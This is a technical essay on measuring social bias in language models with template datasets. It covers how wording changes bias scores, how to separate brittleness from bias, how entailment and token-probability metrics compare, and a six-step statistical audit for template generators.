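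Scores on Winogender, the pronoun test, also changed with wording. The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model changes its answer when "he" becomes "she". For the large version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, adding a descriptive clause after the occupation ("the doctor who was good") raised the score from 15.41 to 25.45. Selvam and colleagues again describe this as less bias, although by their own definition more mismatches mean more bias. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. For example, swapping in synonyms raised the score of a model based on SpanBERT from 5.83 to 7.92, or from 14 to 19 of 240 pairs.

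In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) trained RoBERTa-base on 80,000 SNLI pairs and measured the gender gap as the share of neutral answers for female hypotheses minus the share for male ones. With their original template, the gap was −0.114, meaning the model answered "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often when the hypothesis mentioned a woman. When they put the premise and the hypothesis in the passive ("A bagel was eaten by an accountant"), the gap grew and changed direction, to 0.175.

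Seshadri and colleagues' other two rewordings used the present tense or replaced "a" with "the". All three rewordings average 0.028, so these two must average about −0.046. Seshadri and colleagues describe the change from −0.114 to 0.028 as a 75 percent reduction. But the average is small because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so it isn't evidence that the model treats the genders more equally under the new wordings.

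Their "original" template also differs slightly from the one Dev and colleagues describe, beginning with "An accountant" instead of "The accountant". Sentences about "an accountant" and "a man" are easier to read as describing two different people, so even the article could change how a model compares the sentences.

Rewording didn't always have such large effects. Seshadri and colleagues also wrote 40 new versions of seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a sentiment test by Kiritchenko and Mohammad. In a significance test for gender bias, 27 versions gave the same result as the originals. Nine lost a significant difference, three gained one, and one reversed the direction of the difference.

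All these rewordings kept the same pairings of groups and traits. So did the samples of occupations, because Selvam and colleagues dropped whole words. Neither study manipulated pointwise mutual information (PMI). Both show that scores depend on wording, which is a different problem from leakage.

Uneven pairing could lower an overall score by 28 points, as negation did for the ELMo-based model, only if at least 28 percent of the items moved from combinations that the model always gets right to ones it always gets wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, that requires an MI of at least 0.23 bits, nearly as much as in the invented table of nurses and engineers. A random sample of 100,000 rows from the nationality set has an expected MI of about 0.006 bits, which limits the effect on the overall score to less than 5 points. In a large dataset with only accidental leakage, wording is therefore likely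 to be the bigger source of error in the overall score.

### Separating bias from brittleness

Wording can change a bias score so much partly because models make many errors unrelated to social groups. Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, call this brittleness and propose a way to count it separately from bias.

Baldini and colleagues started from BBNLI, an inference test with about 2,300 items on gender, race and religion in the United States. Its premises come from real texts, and its hypotheses are generalisations built from templates, for example that women are less talented than men for jobs in software engineering. The premise never settles whether the generalisation is true, so the correct label is always neutral, as in Bias-NLI. The four models they tested got 95.3 percent of the items right on average, which left few errors to study.

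They built a harder version, BBNLI-next, in four steps:

1. **New wordings.** They blanked out words in the hypotheses and took the 20 most probable replacements from a BERT model. "Women are equipped poorly compared to men" might become "Women are paid poorly compared to men", for instance.
2. **Adversarial filtering.** They ran three inference models on the results and kept an item only if at least one model gave a non-neutral answer.
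3. **Checking by hand.** One of the researchers spent about 16 hours removing hypotheses that were ungrammatical or no longer expressed a stereotype. In a second round, two researchers labelled the direction of the stereotype, agreed on 93.7 percent of items, and dropped the rest.
4. **Swapped groups.** They added a counterpart with the groups exchanged wherever one was missing, which brought the total to 12,860 items.

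Average accuracy fell to 57.5 percent. The filter caused part of this drop by design, because it used three of the four models to select items that at least one of them got wrong. ALBERT is the fairer test because the filter didn't use it. Its accuracy still fell from about 96 percent to 68.9 percent, so the difficulty wasn't limited to those three models.

Selecting items by a model's mistakes can create associations between groups and traits, as the earlier example of a "hard" test showed. The last step guards against this by giving every phrase about one group a counterpart about the other, but it doesn't balance the topics. Of the 2,550 items on race, 2,438 concern two stereotypes, which link Black people with drugs and with ghettos, while the stereotype of Asian men as feminine has two items. The weighting problem therefore recurs, and the overall race score measures little beyond the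 two stereotypes about Black people.

BBNLI's original bias score also lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. It is the percentage of items with an error in the stereotypical direction (entailment for a stereotype, contradiction for its reverse) minus the percentage with an error in the opposite direction. On BBNLI-next, RoBERTa got about a third of the items wrong, but its bias score is only 0.83 because the two percentages are 16.78 and 15.95.

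Baldini and colleagues instead look at each pair of swapped hypotheses together. If a model gives the same wrong answer to both, they count two errors due to brittleness, because changing the group made no difference. In one example, a model judged that a premise about the wealth gap contradicts the claim that white people live in clean and stable households. It gave the same answer for Black people. If the two answers differ, they count the errors as bias, in the direction of the stereotype or against it. The categories add up to the total error rate:

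| Model | All errors (%) | With the stereotype | Against the stereotype | Same answer for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 29.78 | 7.45 | 7.28 | 15.04 |
| RoBERTa | 31.56 | 9.77 | 8.89 | 12.91 |
| BART | 37.63 | 7.85 | 7.40 | 22.38 |
| ELECTRA | 66.24 | 12.00 | 4.92 | 49.32 |

Brittleness accounts for 41 to 74 percent of the errors. On religion, ELECTRA got 76.34 percent of the items wrong without ever distinguishing between the groups.

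A model can give different answers to two sentences by accident, and the method will still count that as bias. If such accidents are equally likely in both directions, the errors against the stereotype show roughly how common they are. Subtracting them leaves less than one percentage point of stereotypical bias for three of the four models. But that subtraction is essentially the old bias score, which Baldini and colleagues rejected because real associations in opposite directions can cancel out. Publishing both error rates lets readers judge for themselves. In ELECTRA's answers about race, 24.78 percent of items were errors with the stereotype and 2.12 percent were errors against it, a gap that is hard to attribute to accident.

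Baldini and colleagues also prompted four generative models. Overall, between 3 and 7.4 percent of the answers were biased, but rates on the worst topics were much higher and depended on the question asked. Merlinite, an open model trained with Mixtral as its teacher, gave biased answers to 28.7 percent of items about Black people and drugs when the prompt asked whether the hypothesis was true, and to 8.9 percent when it asked whether the premise entailed the hypothesis.

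### Inference compared with token probability

If wording affects inference tests this strongly, another kind of test might be more reliable. The main alternative compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, one with a stereotyped group and one with a contrasting group. Felkner, Lim and May (2025) compared the two methods on the same stereotypes in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*. This study is smaller than their comparison of eleven scoring formulas on seventeen models.

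The test consists of 38,144 sets of three sentences, adapted from an existing token-probability test with 173 harmful claims about LGBTQ+ people. Each set has a hypothesis with the stereotype ("James is a danger to children") and two premises, such as "James is queer" and "James is heterosexual". The main score is the percentage of sets in which the first premise makes entailment more probable than the second does. A score of 50 means no overall preference.

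The nine models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the largest with 1.6 billion parameters. Felkner and colleagues tested each in its original form and in two debiased forms, which had received further training on news or on tweets from the community. They trained all 27 on a general inference dataset before the inference test. The two methods often disagreed about whether debiasing had worked:

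| Model and debiasing data | Token probability, before → after | Inference, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base Uncased, tweets | 74.49 → 41.05 | 62.53 → 51.43 |
| BERT Large Cased, news | 70.69 → 58.52 | 63.22 → 79.50 |
| RoBERTa Base, tweets | 69.18 → 54.34 | 73.48 → 77.65 |
| GPT-2 Medium, tweets | 55.83 → 38.73 | 59.93 → 72.39 |

Across the six BERT and RoBERTa models and their debiased versions, no inference score explained more than 32.8 percent of the variation in the token-probability score. Felkner and colleagues also compared eight inference scores with each other, and only five of the 28 pairs had an R² above 0.5. In one of those five pairs, the two scores differed only in whether the threshold for entailment was 0.25 or 0.5.

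Some of the disagreement may come from how the experiment was run. The inference training came after the debiasing and could have undone part of it. Each model also had only one inference training run. The main score ignores the size of a difference, so it treats entailment probabilities of 0.011 versus 0.010 the same as 0.9 versus 0.1, and tiny fluctuations can change the result.

To find out which words mattered, Felkner and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each wording choice and the difference in the model's scores. Leakage audits also use mutual information, but they calculate it between words within the dataset. The name of the contrasting group should have had almost no influence, yet "straight" was among the strongest factors for both methods, at 0.025 for token probability and 0.023 for inference. The highest value for any factor was only 0.037. Inference responded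 more to the specific stereotype, with "are deviant" at 0.026.

In their abstract, Felkner and colleagues say inference is the method more sensitive to the contrasting group, but in their analysis they say token probability is. The published values slightly favour the analysis, since those for the four contrasting-group words among token probability's top factors total 0.063, against 0.047 for the three on the inference list. They conclude that neither method is better in all cases and recommend using both, along with tests of the finished application. That is reasonable advice, but if the two methods disagree about whether debiasing made a model better or worse, running both doesn't show which one to believe.

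### Results from newer models

Most of these models are now of historical interest. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest run of Bias-NLI, which prompted two open models that Meta released in 2024. Llama 3.1 gave the neutral label an average probability of 81.8 percent, but Llama 3.2 gave it 0.3 percent and gave contradiction 77.0 percent. Lin and colleagues interpret Llama 3.2's result as a failure to do the task at all. That seems right, but a score based only on neutral answers would count it as bias.

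Another reason to doubt the result is that Lin and colleagues used the first 1,000 rows of the dataset. If the generator wrote out all of one occupation's roughly 12,000 rows before starting on the next, the whole test was about a single occupation. A random sample of the same size would have avoided this. They also report that one of their debiasing methods raised Llama 3.1's figure to 99.1 percent, but a model that had only become more inclined to answer "neutral" would improve too.

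Careless wording can even make the expected label wrong. Sun and colleagues, who found gender errors in GPT-5.1, illustrate their test with a premise about a nanny who "makes a face as she sits in front of a pizza". The hypothesis changes "the nanny" to "the man" but keeps "she". They say the premise gives no information about gender, but they overlook the pronoun, which makes "contradiction" a reasonable answer. If many items contain leftover pronouns like this, some of the errors they attribute to stereotypes are correct inferences.

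No published study appears to have repeated the rewordings of Bias-NLI on a current model. The nearest substitute is *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026), which asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypical statements, wording the question in five equivalent ways. A model's answer changed at least once in 17.1 percent of cases. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs, since answers changed in 6.3 percent of cases when the same prompt was run three times, compared with an average of 10.5 percent with three different wordings.

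Each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 points across the wordings, but the ranking was fairly stable. GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest score every time, and most changes in rank were among models in the middle. Changing the task affected the ranking more. When Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into items in the style of three other bias tests, nine of the 28 pairs of models swapped order at least once.

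Other recent results suggest that the form of the task strongly affects bias scores. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a stereotype score of 0.149 when continuing a passage and 0.989 when filling in a blank. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, and found that a new template reversed the sign of a stereotype score for two of them.

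Rewording can also affect whether a model answers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their inhabitants. When the researchers gave map coordinates and reversed the rating scale, the refusal rate for intelligence rose from 10 to 61 percent. The average of the remaining answers may then cover a different set of places, so the score can change even if the model's bias has not.

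### Detecting bias without ranking models

A defender of template tests can accept all of this and reply that the tests were never meant to rank models. Selvam and colleagues point out that Winogender was introduced as a diagnostic that could show the presence of bias but not its absence. Baldini and colleagues likewise warn that correct answers on BBNLI don't show that a model is unbiased.

This reply is largely right. To show that a model relies on a stereotype somewhere, a researcher needs sentences in which changing only the group shifts the answers in a consistent direction. If a model treats a driver as a man in thousands of such pairs, those are still errors even if it does better in the passive voice. Ranking models by bias requires much stronger evidence, because a ranking is valid only if wording affects all models about equally, and the results for negation show that it doesn't.

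The reply is narrower than it may seem. With Seshadri and colleagues' original template, the model gave fewer neutral answers for women, but with the passive version it gave fewer for men. Each result describes the model's behaviour on one template, and neither supports a general claim about which gender the model treats worse. A single contrast can also mislead. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) found in *The Missing Minimal Pair* that replacing the attribute in a stereotype with an alternative can produce logically inconsistent preferences. They recommend varying the attribute as well as the group, and they measure the mutual information between the two in the model's predictions. If a model assigns lower probability to sentences about women whatever the attribute, that preference alone doesn't count as a stereotype.

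Researchers who want to compare models can reduce the problem without collecting more answers by using many templates. Gan and colleagues simulated tests with 200 answers per model and compared the scores with the average over 360 templates. When all 200 answers came from one template, the score was off by 10.63 points on average, and 20.6 percent of model pairs were in the wrong order. Spreading the 200 answers at random over the statements and templates cut the error to 1.86 points and the share of misordered pairs to 4.8 percent.

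## Auditing a template generator before release

The builder of a template dataset can check more than an outside analyst, because the generator can save which word it put in each slot. The six steps below check that record first and then the finished file, since a filter or a bug can make the two differ.

| Step | Input | Computation | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tabulate the fillers | The program's record of slots, fillers and labels | Count the rows for each group–trait pair, in total and per label | A grid of counts | Words outside the recorded slots |
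| 2. Measure PMI across sentences | The finished file | PMI of premise words with hypothesis words, and MI of groups with traits | A ranked list and a total, beside a chance baseline | Links that cancel out between labels |
| 3. Test words against labels | The finished file | Compare each word's label shares with the overall shares | Words that give away a label | Combinations of words |
| 4. Test pairs against labels | The group–trait pairs and their labels | The same test on each pair | Pairs that give away a label | Combinations of three or more words |
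| 5. Train single-sentence classifiers | Hypotheses alone, then premises alone | Train, then test on unseen fillers | Accuracy above the majority label's share | Links between the two sentences |
| 6. Repeat after every filter | Each new version of the file | Steps 1 to 5 | Changes since the last version | Whatever steps 1 to 5 miss |

Three of these steps come from published work. Rudinger and colleagues applied PMI across sentences to SNLI in 2017, *Competency Problems* provides the word test, and single-sentence classifiers have been routine since 2018. Tabulating fillers is ordinary record-keeping. The pair test combines the word test with Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about balancing, and step 6 is a precaution.

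Nobody appears to have run the whole sequence on a template-generated bias test. The PMI measurement by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, covering part of step 2. *Jamp*, a Japanese dataset, applied the word test during generation, but it tests reasoning about time rather than social bias.

### Counting what the program paired

In step 1, the generator saves the template, fillers and label for every row, and the builder counts the rows for each combination of group word and trait word. In a fully crossed design all the counts are equal, so a count that differs points to a bug or a forgotten rule. The builder doesn't need a significance test because the counts cover the whole dataset.

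The grid also exposes duplicate fillers. Anantaprayoon and colleagues translated 271 English occupations into Chinese and had 266 left after removing duplicates. If they had kept the duplicates, some occupations would have counted twice.

Without a published grid, readers have to infer how Bias-NLI combines verbs and objects, partly from its follow-up, *OSCaR*. *OSCaR* says that the verbs are grouped into categories that match suitable objects, which rules out sentences in which a man eats a car. This is better evidence than the original paper gives that the gender set restricts its verbs. *OSCaR* puts that set at about 1.9 million pairs, which works out to 1,930 verb–object combinations for each pairing of an occupation with a gendered word.

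A second set in *OSCaR* pairs words of the same gender, such as "lady" and "woman". The premises use twelve gendered words and the hypotheses use four, which makes 24 same-gender pairings. The paper's total of about 47,000 items implies 1,960 verb–object combinations, so the two sets agree within rounding.

The third set pairs words of opposite gender and is harder to reconstruct. According to the paper, it uses eight male and eight female words, and every opposite-gender combination is valid in both directions. That would make 128 pairings and about 250,000 items, but the paper again gives a size of about 47,000. Presumably the sixteen words are the same twelve and four as before, which gives 24 pairings.

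A slot record leaves out the fixed words in the frame, and it won't match the released file if a later script drops or changes rows. Step 2 therefore starts from the finished text.

### How much association to expect by chance

The builder computes PMI between premise words and hypothesis words, then looks up the scores for the group and trait words. Reading from the top of the ranking would mostly turn up copied words, as it can in SNLI. In a set like Bias-NLI, "bagel" in the premise always comes with "bagel" in the hypothesis, so the pair has a PMI of about 7.5 bits if 184 objects are equally common. The results for the slot words should match the grid from step 1.

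If the program drew its pairs at random, chance unevenness alone will push the MI above zero, as in a random sample from a full crossing. With r group words, c trait words and N independent co-occurrences, the expected value for unrelated words is again roughly:

(r − 1)(c − 1) / 2N nats

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives this from an older result about entropy, the uncertainty of a variable. An entropy estimate for k categories is too low by about (k − 1)/2N. MI is the entropy of the group words plus the entropy of the trait words, minus the entropy of the pairs. There are rc possible pairs, so their entropy is underestimated the most, and subtracting it makes the MI estimate too high.

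For 40 group words, 60 trait words and 10,000 co-occurrences, the formula gives an expected MI of 39 × 59 / 20,000 = 0.115 nats, or 0.17 bits. A builder who expected zero might mistake that for a stereotype. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) also gives the standard deviation of the estimate for unrelated words, √(d/2)/N with d = (r − 1)(c − 1). Here it is 0.0034 nats, so a measured MI of 0.12 nats would be unremarkable, but 0.13 would be more than four standard deviations above chance.

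Steck warns against ranking associations by MI alone when the word lists differ in length, and proposes √(2N × MI) − √d instead. On that scale, the example's MI of 0.13 nats scores 3.0. With the same 10,000 co-occurrences, an MI of only 0.01 nats between two genders and two occupations scores 13.1, which is much stronger evidence of a real link.

Both formulas assume independent observations, but template rows usually aren't independent. Suppose a program draws 10,000 group–trait pairs at random and writes each one with ten activities, making 100,000 rows. The repetition doesn't change the MI, which stays at about 0.115 nats, but with N = 100,000 the formula gives a chance level of 0.0115. The measured MI is then ten times the calculated chance level, and about 300 standard deviations above it, even though the pairs were drawn at random.

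Shuffling gives the right baseline if the builder shuffles pairings instead of rows. The builder lists each of the 10,000 draws once, shuffles the trait words among them, repeats each new pairing across the ten activities and computes the mutual information (MI). Doing this many times shows the range of MI values that chance produces.

Neuroscientists use the same method to measure how much information nerve cells carry. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* estimates the upward bias as the average over 100 shuffles of the data, and counts a cell as informative only if its real value exceeds the largest shuffled one.

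Subtracting the shuffled average slightly overcorrects when there is a real association, according to simulations in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*. This happens because the upward bias is larger when the variables share less information. The overcorrection hardly matters for detecting a fault, but a builder who publishes the corrected MI should expect it to be a little low.

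A fully crossed design needs no chance baseline, since its mutual information should be exactly zero. For a random design, the baseline only helps the builder decide whether to look for a faulty rule, because pairs that are uneven by chance can do the same harm as pairs made uneven by a faulty rule.

### Words that give away the label

*Competency Problems* treats any link between a single word and a label as an artifact. "Amazing" may be common in positive film reviews, but a reader who understands "hardly amazing" can't rely on the word alone. The paper's test for such links is:

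z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative (1/3 for SNLI). The z value is the gap between p̂ and p₀ in standard deviations.

To limit false alarms, the paper uses a Bonferroni correction, which is like the Holm–Bonferroni procedure but applies the strictest threshold to every test. With an error rate of 0.01 and 28,000 words in SNLI, the threshold for each word is 0.01/28,000, or about one in 2.8 million, which requires a z-score of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches that score if 57 percent of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 35.7 percent.

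Many SNLI words exceed the threshold. Some were already familiar, such as "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" for contradiction, "outdoors" and "animal" for entailment, and "vacation" and "competition" for neutral. Others are common words that lean slightly toward one label. "For" and "to" have the two highest z values for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. PMI would rank such words far down because it doesn't account for how much evidence there is for each.

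The paper also explains why large datasets fail this test so often. Suppose a writer produces balanced examples with two labels but discards a tenth of those in which a certain word has the "wrong" label. The word then has the other label 1/(2 − 0.1) = 52.6 percent of the time. Collecting more data from the same writer leaves the imbalance the same size but makes it detectable, at about 9,000 occurrences of the word for a z of 5.

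To see whether models learn these links, the researchers fed single words to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average predicted probability for the label was higher in the high-z group, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had therefore learned word–label links, but the high-z groups mix strong cues with weak ones, so the averages don't show how much a weak correlation affects predictions. One-word inputs are also very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge.

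Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, takes nearly the opposite view of common words and tries to keep them out of the results. The starting point is local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies a word's PMI with a label by the number of times they occur together. Román Jaimes replaces that number with its logarithm:

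LF-LMI(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [P(l | w) / P(l)]

The table compares the two rankings for two-word phrases and the contradiction label in SNLI. The z values come from putting Román Jaimes's published counts into the formula from *Competency Problems*.

| Phrase | Occurrences | Contradictions | Rank by LMI | Rank by LF-LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 6 | 1 | 60 |
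| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 2 | 2 | 68 |
| nobody has | 340 | 100% | Below 15 | 14 | 26 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 1 | Below 15 | 33 |
| man is | 56,721 | 36% | 12 | Below 15 | 13 |

Under the test's assumptions, a z of 33 rules out chance as the explanation for "in the", which Román Jaimes calls noise. The phrase is a weak cue with strong evidence behind it, and whether that makes it an artifact depends on the purpose. LF-LMI is good at finding phrases that nearly always appear with the contradiction label, which is what someone writing counterexamples needs. But it has no cut-off, so it would still list a top fifteen for a dataset with only trivial leaks. An audit needs the z test to measure the evidence for a leak and the label share to measure its size.

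In a template dataset, the choice matters less because the program uses most fillers about equally often. Counting rows as independent evidence is a bigger danger. If a program assigns a label to each of 100 pairings with "nurse" and writes each pairing into 120 rows, n should be 100, not 12,000. This raises the threshold for "nurse" from 35.5 to 57 percent.

The builder should also count premise words and hypothesis words separately. If "woman" in the premise always appeared with the entailment label and "woman" in the hypothesis always appeared with the contradiction label, a combined count could show no correlation between the word and either label.

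Testing each word for a significant correlation with the label can flag words that aren't faults and pass words that aren't harmless. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with another food leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only the link with "pizza" is spurious. If half of all reviews contain a negation, "isn't" and "delicious" may not predict anything on their own, although both affect the meaning.

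Eisenstein concludes that finding harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. Builders of bias tests have that knowledge for the words that matter most. Changing "man" to "woman" should alter the label only where the premise states a gender or a definition implies one. A correlation between a group or trait word and one label is therefore a defect, while a similar correlation for "nothing" may simply come from how contradictions work.

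### Pairs and whole sentences

Step 4 applies the z test to pairs of words. *Competency Problems* also treats a pair, a verb and a preposition, as one feature in a different task: deciding whether "with forks" belongs to "ate" or to "spaghetti" in "We ate spaghetti with forks". In a bias test, the pair is a group word and a trait word. In the earlier dataset, 200 of 250 woman–nurse rows were entailments, which gives that pair a z of 9.5 if the rows are independent, although neither word alone leans towards a label.

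Limiting the test to group–trait pairs makes it much more sensitive. With 164 occupations, six gendered words and three labels, there are 2,952 tests, and the threshold is a z-score of about 4.5. A pair whose rows are labeled entailment half the time, instead of a third of the time, reaches that threshold after about 160 independent rows. If the builder tested every pair from a 28,000-word vocabulary, the same pair would need about 370 rows.

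As Schwartz and Stanovsky warned, combinations of more than two words can also leak the label. The pair woman–nurse could look perfectly balanced across labels even if every such row about food were an entailment and every such row about cars were a contradiction. A builder could test triples, but their number grows quickly and each appears in fewer rows.

Trained classifiers can detect such combinations without a list, if each combination falls within one sentence. The usual test trains one classifier on hypotheses alone and another on premises alone. In template data, premises need this check as much as hypotheses do, because the program writes both.

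Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, ran this test on ten datasets and found leakage in all of them. They also propose a score called Progressive Evaluation of Cluster Outliers (PECO), which looks for groups of similar sentences that share a label. They feed single sentences to a model trained on full pairs, take its internal representation of each sentence and sort these into 50 clusters. For each cluster they compute how far its mix of labels is from the overall mix:

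s = ⅓ Σ [P(label) − P(label | cluster)]²

With three equally common labels, a cluster with a typical mix scores 0 and a cluster with a single label scores 0.22. PECO combines the 50 scores by counting how many exceed each possible threshold and taking the area under the resulting curve. A builder can also plot the clusters to see which sentences to read first.

| Dataset | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Points above majority label | PECO |
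|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 71.6 | 37.8 | 0.400 |
| ANLI, written to fool models | 48.2 | 14.7 | 0.363 |
| CAugNLI, edited to change the labels | 39.0 | 5.1 | 0.351 |
| SNLI, debiased version | 65.3 | 29.8 | 0.059 |
| MNLI, debiased version | 57.1 | 20.9 | 0.055 |

PECO is a poor substitute for the classifier. The two debiased datasets have the lowest PECO scores in the table, yet their hypotheses predict the label far better than CAugNLI's do. PECO also measures only how far cluster scores exceed that of the least imbalanced cluster, because its area runs from the lowest cluster score to the highest. If each of the 50 clusters contained a single label, all would score 0.22, and PECO would be zero even though the dataset leaks completely.

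A classifier's score also depends on the model used. On SNLI hypotheses, Saxon and colleagues reached 71.6 percent with RoBERTa-large, while Román Jaimes reached 61.6 percent with the much smaller ELECTRA-Small. A low score from a weak model is therefore little evidence that the templates are free of leakage.

In a design like Bias-NLI, "The woman ate a bagel" appears once for each of 164 occupations. If the builder splits the rows into training and test sets at random, both sets will contain copies of that hypothesis, and the classifier can score well by remembering whole sentences. Holding out entire activities for the test set forces it to rely on the fillers. The fair baseline for its score is the share of the most common label, which may be well above a third.

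Neither classifier can detect a link between an occupation in the premise and a gender in the hypothesis. To check for one, the builder can train a third classifier on only those two words. It should do no better than always predicting the majority label, unless the label follows from the words' definitions.

### Repeating the tests after every filter

A clean result applies only to the version that the builder tested. *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning* (Akyürek, Paik and colleagues, 2022) introduced BBNLI, which was built from hand-written hypotheses. It was fairly even, with 3 to 11 premises and 5 to 11 stereotypical hypotheses for each of its 16 stereotypes. After Baldini and colleagues turned it into BBNLI-next, one stereotype was gone and the others had between 2 and 2,232 items each. They published the counts, so readers can see the imbalance.

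Filtering can also reduce leakage. *Competency Problems* repeated its word test on a part of SNLI that another method had classified as ambiguous, and found far fewer significant words than in a random sample of the same size. The sizes must match because a smaller dataset produces fewer significant words even if its bias is unchanged. A builder who deletes a fifth of the rows should therefore compare the result with random deletions of the same size. If rows with the same pairing tend to fail the filter together, the random deletions should also remove them together.

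The last test has to use the released file because generating new examples to remove known correlations may also add new ones. Saxon and colleagues suggest that this happened in the debiased versions of SNLI and MNLI.

### When every correct answer is neutral

A dataset with a single label passes steps 3 to 5 whatever it contains. In Bias-NLI, where the only label is neutral, the PMI of every word and every pair with that label is log 1 = 0, and so is LF-LMI. No classifier can beat the 100 percent accuracy of always guessing neutral, and every PECO cluster has the same label mix as the whole dataset. The z formula gives 0/0 with p₀ = 1. An auditor who copied p₀ = 1/3 from SNLI would instead see the dataset fail, with a z of about 155 for a word that occurs 12,000 times.

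For such a dataset, the informative steps are the grid and the PMI between premise and hypothesis.

A model that always answers "neutral" also gets a perfect score on such a dataset, and counting only stereotypical errors doesn't expose it. Anantaprayoon and colleagues average three error rates: entailment for stereotypical pairs, contradiction for anti-stereotypical pairs, and either of these answers for occupations with no stereotype. All three are zero for this model, so it appears unbiased.

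The remedy is to include control items for which "neutral" is the wrong label. *OSCaR* does this with its same-gender and opposite-gender sets, in which "The lady bought a bagel" entails "The woman bought a bagel" and contradicts "The man bought a bagel".

In one of the paper's examples, a GloVe model gave entailment a probability of 97 percent when the premise mentioned a matriarch and the hypothesis a woman. After a debiasing method removed gender information from the embeddings, entailment fell to 16 percent and neutral rose to 62 percent. Items like this one can catch that change, which would improve the model's score on a test with only neutral items.

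The scores for control items have to stay separate, because a model that always answered "neutral" would be right about 95 percent of the time if both control sets were pooled with the 1.9 million neutral items.

Control items can also leak their labels. In *OSCaR*, items whose premise contains an occupation are always neutral, while those whose premise contains a gendered word are entailments or contradictions. If a mixture had equal numbers of each label, a premise-only classifier could identify every neutral item and guess between the other two labels, reaching about 67 percent accuracy. This matters little if a model never trains on the items, but it would make them poor training data.

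Sun and colleagues come closer to a solution, because their templates for the male-occupation cue keep the occupation and the "He" in the hypothesis whatever the label. The remaining cue is a "He" that appears in the premise only in the non-neutral version. Akyürek and colleagues avoid that problem by adding test hypotheses with all three labels to the premises they use for stereotypes. Baldini and colleagues, however, used only the stereotype items, so every item in their extended version is neutral again.

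A template can remove the remaining cues by putting two people in each premise. Take the premise "The accountant met the nurse. The accountant is a man." It supports four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The accountant is a man. | Entailment |
| The accountant is a woman. | Contradiction |
| The nurse is a man. | Neutral |
| The nurse is a woman. | Neutral |

The program then writes the other three versions of the premise by changing the stated gender and which person it describes. Every premise now has the same mix of labels, and so does every hypothesis. For example, "The nurse is a woman" is neutral twice, an entailment once and a contradiction once. No pairing of an occupation with a gender predicts the label, and a model that always answers "neutral" fails every control item.

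With the extra person, a model may also fail by confusing the accountant with the nurse. Errors from this confusion should depend on the gender stated in the premise, whichever occupation it belongs to. A stereotype would instead make results differ between occupations when the stated gender is the same.

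## Removing the associations, and what remains afterwards

A builder who finds an uneven pairing in a template dataset can usually remove it completely by generating more sentences. Removing an association from a model that has already learned it is much harder. In several experiments, when researchers weakened one shortcut, the model came to rely more on another.

### Four ways to repair the same table

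The invented table has 400 pairs each for woman–nurse and man–engineer, and 100 each for woman–engineer and man–nurse. All four repairs below give the cells equal weight, which brings every PMI to zero. They differ in how many sentences they need and how precise a score they give. The last column is for a hypothetical model that answers "neutral" to 30 percent of the stereotypical items and 50 percent of the others, for a balanced score of 40 percent.

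| Repair | What the builder does | Rows afterwards | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the crossing | Generates 300 more rows for each small cell | 1,600 | 1.2 points |
| Delete the surplus | Removes 300 rows from each large cell | 400 | 2.4 points |
| Reweight | Counts each row in a large cell 0.625 times and each row in a small cell 2.5 times | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| Add swapped copies | Copies every row with "man" and "woman" exchanged | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

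The standard errors assume independent rows, which template rows rarely are, so the larger datasets are less precise than these figures suggest.

Generating the missing rows is the natural choice if the generator still works. But if a reviewer deleted those rows because they sounded odd, the odd sentences will come back. The builder can avoid this by deleting rows in matched sets. In Bias-NLI, each combination of an occupation and an activity comes in six versions, one for each gendered word. If the builder keeps a combination only when all six versions pass the filter, the design stays fully crossed. However, a filter that rejects 10 percent of rows at random leaves only about 53 percent of the sets intact (0.9⁶). The loss is smaller when the filter rejects rows because of the activity, since all six versions then tend to fail together.

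Reweighting needs no new sentences or model answers. Each cell's weight is its expected count divided by its actual count, here 250/400 and 250/100, which is the inverse of the ratio inside the PMI formula. Reweighting corrects the example's score from 34 to 40 percent, but the 1,000 weighted rows have an effective sample size of about 640 by the usual formula. If a small cell had a single row, that row would get a weight of 250 and account for a quarter of the score. Reweighting cannot correct for an empty cell, because there are no rows to weight.

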